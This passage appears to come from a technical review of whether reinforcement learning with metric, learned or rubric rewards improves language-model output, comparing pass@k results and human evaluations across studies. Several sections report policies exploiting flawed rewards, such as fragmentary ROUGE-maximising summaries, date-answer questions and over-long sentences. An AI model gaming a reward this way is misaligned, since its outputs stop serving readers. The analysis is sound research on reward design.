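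Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On a contest test, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, so it could easily have written them. A model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its base at every *k*, which suggests that new information has to come from outside the base model.

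One reply is that correct answers can come from bad reasoning, and that the base model will guess some correctly in hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter version of pass@*k* that also requires correct reasoning, and concludes that training does promote such reasoning. Yue and colleagues had already checked for this problem by reading the base model's reasoning on 25 hard problems from one test, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. That check covered few problems, but guessing can't explain the programming results, because those answers must pass a set of tests.

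Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline at large *k* but attribute it to overtraining on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1, so more training on it can't raise pass@256 and may narrow the model's range of solutions. In their runs, the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Training can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, although under the usual recipe the larger losses hide the gains.

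The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When applied after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) adds that a run learns a new action only after that action has won in enough groups of attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that training sharpens the model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its ability.

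Results conflict for agents, which take many steps and use tools. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their developers' finished versions on three benchmarks. By its measure, the finished version gained less from repeated attempts, up to 128, in 36 of 42 cases. On a simulated shopping task, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% of problems in 128 attempts, while the finished version solved 56%. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the trained model stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

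The two studies tested different things. Oh and colleagues used public models whose training included much more than reinforcement learning, and they gave the base models a more forgiving interface. Zhu and colleagues isolated reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves. Their trained model's individual actions were no better on average than the base model's, but it recovered from mistakes more often. After a deliberately inserted error in a programming task, it succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

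### From checkable answers to prose

Yue and colleagues' argument fits fluency and short-range coherence well. A fluent base model can already write a good paragraph, so training is likely to mainly make good paragraphs more common. That can still be worthwhile, since a reader usually sees only one output, not all 256. The narrower range of outputs would matter more to a novelist who wants 20 different openings than to someone who needs one translated contract.

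The base model's performance at large *k* is also much harder to use when the outputs are prose. A program can find the one correct answer among 256 samples, but nothing can reliably find the best paragraph. Choosing the best of 16 samples would improve quality by 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect judge, but by only 0.53 with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality. A trained policy could beat selection even if the base model could also have produced every text it writes, but if it was trained with the same verifier, it learns the same errors.

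Length also affects the comparison. Suppose each sentence has a 90% chance of fitting with what came before, independently of the others. A 20-sentence passage then has a 12% chance of containing no lapse, and a set of 16 has an 87% chance of including at least one such passage. For a 100-sentence story, the chance of no lapse is about one in 38,000, so best-of-16 would almost never have a flawless story to choose. If training raised the rate for each sentence to 98%, about one story in eight would have no lapse. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in their agents, whose individual actions were ordinary for the base model even though it was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. A verifier that scores each paragraph during beam search could achieve part of that improvement without training, so for long texts it is a fairer baseline for the trained policy than best-of-*n*.

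## What human raters found when learned rewards trained the model

Several research groups have fine-tuned text generators by reinforcement learning and then asked people to judge the results. How much each study can show depends on how the automatic metrics changed, which text the raters preferred, who the raters were, how many texts they judged, and whether a comparison isolates the reward. The generators in the studies from 2016 to 2020 wrote much worse than a current base model does. These studies are still worth reading because some of them compared models that differed only in the reward, which recent studies seldom do.

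### Google's translation system and its BLEU reward

The early case most like the translation team's comes from Google. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an English-to-French system that its developers trained on human translations and then fine-tuned using a reward formula based on sentence-level BLEU, rather than a learned reward. Raters saw four translations of each of 500 sentences side by side and scored them from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

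| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.81 points, but the human ratings stayed about the same. If the paired differences in ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the effect of reinforcement learning on ratings would run from about −0.11 to +0.07. At the upper end of that interval, the training would have closed about a fifth of the gap to human translators.

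The developers suggested that 500 sentences might be too few, that the BLEU gain might be too small for raters to notice, or that BLEU might not match what raters value. Kocmi and colleagues later estimated that raters agree with a BLEU gain of this size only about 60% of the time, so the result is unsurprising. A gain of about 0.4 points on the English-to-German development set disappeared on the test set. The developers doubted that the extra stage improved anything except BLEU and left it out of their experiments on production data.

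### A ROUGE reward that damaged readability

A bigger metric gain can come with much worse text. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. For each of 100 articles, five crowdworkers scored the unlabelled summaries from 1 to 10.

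| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One reinforcement-learning summary of a report about racing drivers scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1 but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." The fragments contained the right words, and ROUGE doesn't penalise incomplete sentences. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

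The third row comes from a weighted sum of the two training objectives:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{supervised}}$$

The supervised term kept the policy's sentences close to human-written ones, much as a KL penalty keeps a policy close to its base model. The mixed model gained only about half as much ROUGE-1 as the pure reinforcement-learning model, yet raters scored it highest. But its 0.28-point readability lead over the supervised model is weak evidence of improvement, because a gap that size could easily arise by chance if the articles' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5. The pure reinforcement-learning model's fall to 4.18 in readability is far too large to be due to chance.

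### Three learned rewards for one question generator

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, kept the generator, the data and the algorithm fixed and changed only the learned reward. Their generator read a document and wrote a question that needed facts from several places in it. They fine-tuned it with three rewards, separately and together:

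- **Fluency:** how predictable the question's wording was to a language model.
- **Relevance:** a classifier's estimate that the question belonged to the document. The classifier had learned to tell real questions from corrupted ones. Some of the corrupted questions came from other documents, and others had one name swapped for another, which often made them illogical.
- **Answerability:** a question-answering model's confidence in its best answer.

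Six workers rated questions for 200 documents without knowing which model had written them, with three ratings per question.

| Reward | BLEU | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.46 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 67% | 11.8% |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 61% | 10.7% |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 70% | 4.4% |
| Answerability | 13.95 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 46% | 11.0% |
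| All three | 15.41 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 53% | 10.0% |

Every reward raised BLEU, and combining them raised it most, but raters preferred the questions from the model trained on the relevance reward. Part of the BLEU gain came from shorter questions, since the base model's were 1.44 times as long as the references and every trained version's were shorter than that.

The table understates the benefit of the relevance reward because the workers judged relevance and answerability only for readable questions. About 59% of the base model's questions were both readable and answerable, compared with 67% after training with the relevance reward.

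The answerability reward failed the same way Hosking and Riedel's rewards had. The question-answering model assigned its highest confidence to dates, so the policy learned to generate questions with dates as answers. "What year" questions rose from 11.2% of the total to 45.0%, and many of them made no sense for the document.

The relevance reward improved fluency more than the fluency reward did, by 0.26 points compared with 0.09. The language model behind the fluency reward gave low scores to correct questions with rare names, and a high score to at least one question that repeated a name. The relevance classifier's training data included many illogical questions labelled as bad, and its scores correlated with both the fluency and relevance ratings.

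Xie and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward correlates with human ratings before training on it. This check takes little effort and would have ruled out their answerability reward. It isn't sufficient, though, because Hosking and Riedel's rewards partly matched human ratings and training on them still made the questions worse.

### Learned rewards against ROUGE in summarisation

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of summaries of 500 news articles. They then trained an existing summariser with this reward in place of ROUGE-L.

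The learned reward lowered ROUGE-L from 38.5 to 37.5 but raised the average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. Three raters judged summaries of 20 articles. The learned reward's summary scored higher on 15 articles and lower on three, or higher on 83% of the articles without a tie (exact 95% interval 59% to 96%). The sample is large enough to show which reward was better, but not by how much.

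Length probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers stopped the new version from adding sentences once a summary reached roughly the original system's usual length. Fluency probably doesn't either, because reinforcement learning affected only which sentences were chosen, and a separate, fixed model then rewrote them. One visible change was less repetition, with redundant sentences in two of the 20 summaries under the learned reward, compared with six under ROUGE-L.

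Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked on a much larger scale. They first trained models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens by imitating the posters' own summaries. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained reward models on them, and fine-tuned the summarisers with a KL penalty.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a learned reward to the post authors' summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model with ten times as many parameters, the figure was only 43%. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of a larger policy's advantage over the supervised model it started from. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the post authors' about 65% of the time.

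Labellers also scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage (how much of the post's important information they contained), accuracy, coherence (how easy they were to read on their own, which overlaps with fluency) and overall quality. The policies beat their supervised base models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger policy's summaries scored 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its base model's.

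ROUGE was a poor guide to these improvements. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, which is chance level, between summaries from the trained policies. The reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time, but they were biased towards longer summaries. When a human edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

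The reward model also worked better than ROUGE as a target. In best-of-*n* selection, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward model. But when an earlier version of the reward model was used for training, only light training improved the summaries. Heavy training made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

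This is strong evidence that the text improved and that the learned reward caused much of the improvement. It is less clear whether a cheaper method would have done as well. Labelling took thousands of hours, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to run the obvious comparison, spending the same labelling budget on more human-written summaries for supervised training.

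### Reward models for stories and essays

By 2025, language models could write fluent sentences with little difficulty, and research had moved to open-ended writing such as stories and essays. A reward for such writing has to measure quality beyond correctness. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 reward models and LLM judges on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, with human preferences for each pair. Both texts in a pair were grammatical, factually accurate and about equally long.

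Ordinary reward models, which output only a score, did little better than chance. Generative reward models, which write an assessment first, were about 30% more accurate, but results for both varied greatly by genre. An ordinary reward model's apparent skill at judging writing may therefore come mostly from responding to errors and length. If so, a policy trained on that reward has little left to learn once its text is correct.

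In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a generative reward model for stories from over 4,000 pairs that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters gave only their choices, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the analyses. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that reached the screenwriter's choice whichever story came first. The reward model was first trained to imitate these, then trained by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models agreed. It matched the screenwriters' preferences 68% of the time.

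That figure can be turned into a correlation. If the reward and the screenwriters' judgment of quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that both put in the same order is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54 between the reward and story quality. At that correlation, using the reward to choose the best of 16 stories would raise quality by about 0.95 standard deviations. The correlation is probably lower among stories from a single policy. Still, 68% is respectable for a matter of taste, given that labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on news summaries agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time.

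The researchers then trained a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories and report that it significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. That result is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because the model had also received extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story text. Two other baselines are more relevant: the same model before reinforcement learning, and the same algorithm with an ordinary reward model.

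### Gains that came before reinforcement learning

*Writer-R1* (2026) compared two ways of making rubrics for a 4-billion-parameter writing model: generating them directly and building them inductively. Each kind of rubric shaped both the supervised training and the later reward. The scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are from WritingBench, which uses a critic model to grade the texts.

| Rubrics | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Gain |
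|---|---|---|---|
| Generated directly | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.047 |
| Built inductively | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.047 |

The inductive model finished 0.097 ahead, but the whole lead existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning added 0.047 with either kind of rubric. The inductive model had less room to improve, so its reward may have been somewhat better despite the equal gain. Much of that gain may also have come from training effects that both runs shared, which a run with shuffled rewards would reveal. A model assigned these scores, so they don't show whether readers would notice any of the differences.

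### Human ratings without a clear comparison

*RLMR* (2025) combines a writing reward model with a verifier that checks whether the text follows the prompt's explicit constraints, and adjusts the balance between them during training. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, its policy won 45.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on the writing reward alone and 33.5% of comparisons with one trained on a fixed weighting of the two rewards.

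Comparing policies that differ only in their reward is the right design, but win rates below 50% are hard to interpret without the losses. A win rate of 33.5%, or 67 wins in 200 comparisons, would be a clear advantage if there were 33 losses and 100 ties, but no advantage if there were 67 losses and 66 ties.

Three annotators with undergraduate degrees preferred texts by *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a system for writing very long texts, overall to those by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Because these are different models with different training, the result can't show what reinforcement learning added. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) has the same limitation, because crowdworkers compared its summaries with those of another group's system.

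LLM judges gave *LongWriter-Zero* win rates of 62% to 98.2%. Human annotators gave it lower win rates because they declared more ties when the differences were subtle.

### A judge that compares stories on one criterion at a time

The largest human comparison between a recent policy and its own base model comes from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the base model as the judge. For each prompt the policy writes *G* stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion. A story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

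$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers story } i \text{ to story } j]$$

Every 100 steps, the researchers add a new criterion to the rubric and give it half of the total weight. The older criteria share the other half, so the fourth criterion would count for 1/2 and the first three for 1/6 each. The researchers change the target to give the policy less time to exploit the judge's errors on any one criterion. When they trained on a complete, fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the base model did not consistently improve.

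Three professional annotators judged 500 pairs each and preferred the trained policy's story to the base model's 70.5% of the time. With only three annotators, shared or unusual tastes matter more than the number of pairs. If each annotator's judgments correlate with one another at 0.02, the 1,500 judgments provide only as much information as about 137 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 78%, still clearly above 50%.

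GPT-5.2, judging a fiction benchmark, gave the policy a similar win rate of 73.9%, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on a fixed rubric. The advantage of the changing rubric depends on the test, however. On a second benchmark, the fixed rubric raised the base model's score from 77.0 to 80.3, and the changing rubric raised it to 80.9. The human raters compared the policy only with the base model, so their win rate can't show whether readers would notice a difference between policies trained with the two rewards.

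It is surprising that a 4-billion-parameter model could usefully judge its own stories. Dash and colleagues got no gain in instruction following when a frozen copy of their model marked responses against a checklist. A small model may find it easier to compare two responses than to score each on its own, or fiction may have left more room for improvement than instruction following did.

Motwani and colleagues also tested the judge without any training. The base model wrote several stories, compared each with all the others, and returned the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 judged the selected stories better than single stories, even with only two candidates, and the advantage grew with more candidates. Having human raters compare the trained policy's stories with stories selected this way would show how much the training itself added.

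### Rubrics learned from expert writing

Li and colleagues, whose *Aligning Autoresearch* showed LLM judges preferring model-written sections to published ones, went on to train a writer with their revised rubrics. They call the method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It alternates two steps:

1. Revise the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score expert text as far above the current model's text as possible.
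2. Train the model by reinforcement learning on scores from those rubrics.

The cycle can repeat until the first step reveals no gap. The rubrics serve as a discriminator, but their criteria are in plain language.

The writer was Qwen3.5-27B, trained with GRPO on groups of 16 outputs. A much larger Qwen model applied the rubrics during training, and GPT-5.6 applied them in the final evaluation. There were three tasks:

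- **Paper sections.** The model read a computer-science paper with one section missing and wrote that section. The training set had 2,244 examples from 561 papers.
- **Stories.** The model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain book and wrote the next 300 or so. The training set had 2,290 examples from 229 books.
- **Wikipedia.** The model wrote a section of an article from its title and heading. The training set had 1,187 examples.

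Each prompt gave the length of the human version and asked for a text within about 15% of it, so greater length is unlikely to explain the gains. On the scale below, human text scores 10.

| Task | Base model | After RL-XAR | Blind human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 16 to 2 for RL-XAR |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 to 1 for RL-XAR |
| Wikipedia | 2.7 | 4.0 | – |

The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for win rates this close to 100%, so it is better to use an exact interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the true win rate at which 16 or more wins in 18 would happen only 2.5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the interval is 65% to 99% for the paper sections and 75% to 100% for the stories. Both intervals are well above 50%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain either result.

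Bias is a bigger concern than sample size, because the raters were the study's own authors. They didn't know which model had written which text, but the base model tended to turn each section into a short version of the whole paper, with unnecessary numerical results. The learned rubrics penalised this pattern, and raters who had spent months on the problem would spot it quickly. For the paper sections, the authors judged texts about their own papers, so they were good judges of accuracy and focus but not typical readers. Li and colleagues call both studies small and preliminary. Independent raters might well favour the same model, but by a smaller margin.

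### Scores on rubrics outside the training

The paper-section experiment used three sets of rubrics. Li and colleagues trained on the first set, then learned a second set to target the faults of the resulting policy and trained again. They learned a third set in the same way but used it only for evaluation. The headline scores of 8.1 and 9.6 are each model's lowest across the three sets.

| Model | First set | Second set | Third set |
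|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After one round, the policy scored above human text on the rubrics it had trained on. It didn't improve on the third set of rubrics, and on the second it fell 3.4 points from the base model's 10.4. The second set was designed to find the policy's faults, so a low score is unsurprising, but the drop from the base model means training had made the writing worse by those criteria.

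The second round repaired the damage and raised the score on the third set from 8.4 to 9.6. This rise is the best automatic evidence of improvement on paper sections, because the third set was not used in training.

There was only one round for stories, and the final evaluation used the same rubrics as the training, with a different judge. The rise from 2.8 to 8.2 is therefore comparable to the rise from 8.1 to 11.0 in the table, which didn't carry over to the other rubrics. It also isn't good evidence that the policy writes better stories than Claude 5 Opus, which scored 6.8 without any training on those rubrics. A variant whose rubrics kept changing during training reached 6.0 on the fixed story rubrics, so some of the gain probably carries over. The 19-to-1 vote is more convincing than any of these scores, even though the raters were biased.

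Simple counts revealed a side effect that the story rubrics had missed.

| Feature | Human | Base model | RL-XAR | RL-XAR with style counts in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training doubled the average sentence length, from somewhat too short to far too long. For the last column, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a factor based on 12 such features. A feature got full marks if it was within one standard deviation of the human passage, and fewer the further away it was. The policy's style moved back towards the human figures, and its rubric score stayed at 8.2. A reward that combines a judge with a few counts may therefore be safer than a judge alone.

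### Why Wikipedia improved less

On Wikipedia sections, the trained model scored only 4.0, compared with 8.9 for GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak. Using the learned rubrics, that judge scored human text above model text by 2.22 points on stories and 1.95 on papers, but only 1.10 on Wikipedia. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a model plausibly learns less from a reward that barely separates good text from bad.

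The task may be another reason. The model had to write an encyclopedia section without sources, so its score depended partly on facts it had learned in earlier training, and a reward for good writing can't supply the facts it was missing.

### What the ablations isolate

Li and colleagues' ablations mostly test the rubrics as judges, by varying the model that applies them, the model that revises them and the quality of the human examples. In the quality test, human text outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for weak ones. This suggests that the scores reflect quality and not just signs of human authorship. However, another language model had sorted the papers by quality, and it may favor the same features as the rubrics.

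None of the ablations trained a policy on the unrevised rubrics or on shuffled scores. The human votes show that the authors preferred the trained policy to the base model, but not that the learned rubrics were responsible. Ordinary rubrics with the same length limit might have produced part of the gain. The closest test is the second round on paper sections, where the score on the third set rose by 1.2 points with new rubrics. That round also added more training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

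### The studies compared

| Study | Reward | Automatic result | Human result | Comparison that helps isolate the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | BLEU | BLEU +0.81 | No change on 500 sentences | None beyond the base model |
| Paulus and colleagues | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-1 +2.9 | Readability fell by 2.6 out of 10 on 100 articles | Mixed objective |
| Xie and colleagues | Relevance classifier | BLEU +1.4 | Fluency rose by 0.26 out of 5 on 200 documents | Two other learned rewards |
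| Böhm and colleagues | Reward model | ROUGE-L −1.0 | Higher rating on 15 of 20 articles | ROUGE-L as the reward |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reward model | ROUGE near chance among policies | Beat human summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a larger supervised model | Selection by ROUGE |
| *RLMR* | Reward model and constraint verifier | Higher writing score than a fixed weighting | Won 45.5% against the writing reward alone on 200 prompts | Two other rewards |
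| *LongWriter-Zero* | Learned reward | LLM-judge win rates of 62% to 98.2% | Three annotators preferred it to two other models | None in the human ratings |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Generative reward model | – | Reward matched screenwriters 68% of the time | Ordinary reward model |
| *Writer-R1* | Rubrics | +0.047 out of 1 from reinforcement learning | – | Two kinds of rubric, with equal gains |
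| Motwani and colleagues | Pairwise LLM judge | 73.9% LLM-judge win rate | Won 70.5% against its base model, with three annotators | Fixed rubric, rated by an LLM judge |
| Li and colleagues (RL-XAR) | Learned rubrics | 8.1 to 9.6 and 2.8 to 8.2 out of 10 | Won 16 to 2 and 19 to 1, with authors as raters | None |

### Where fluency, coherence and style improved

The evidence is weakest for fluency. Among the studies that rated it separately, the clearest gain from a learned reward was in Xie and colleagues' work on question generation, where about one in eight of the base model's questions was unreadable. Raters in recent studies judged overall preference, content or instruction following, so their ratings don't show that a learned reward makes a current model more fluent.

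There is stronger evidence for gains in coherence, though the term covers several different improvements. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries became easier to read on their own, and Böhm and colleagues' repeated themselves less. RL-XAR's paper sections kept to their purpose and stopped restating the rest of the paper. All of these improve the choice and arrangement of content. RankGen's raters likewise gave relevance and flow as their reasons far more often than grammar.

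The recent gains look largest in style. RL-XAR's base model often used clichéd similes, such as air that hung "like a warm cloth", and didn't match the voice of the book it was continuing. Its raters preferred the trained version almost every time. Style is also the easiest thing for a reward to push too far, as the 27-word sentences show.

Each successful reward could detect a frequent, visible fault in the base model's output: illogical questions, repeated sentences, missing information or stock similes. The answerability reward couldn't detect a senseless question, and the BLEU reward had no direct way to detect the faults that still separated Google's system from a human translator. The translation team could read 50 of the base model's passages and note the most common fault. If the verifier doesn't score passages with that fault lower than corrected versions, training on its scores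 is unlikely to fix the problem.
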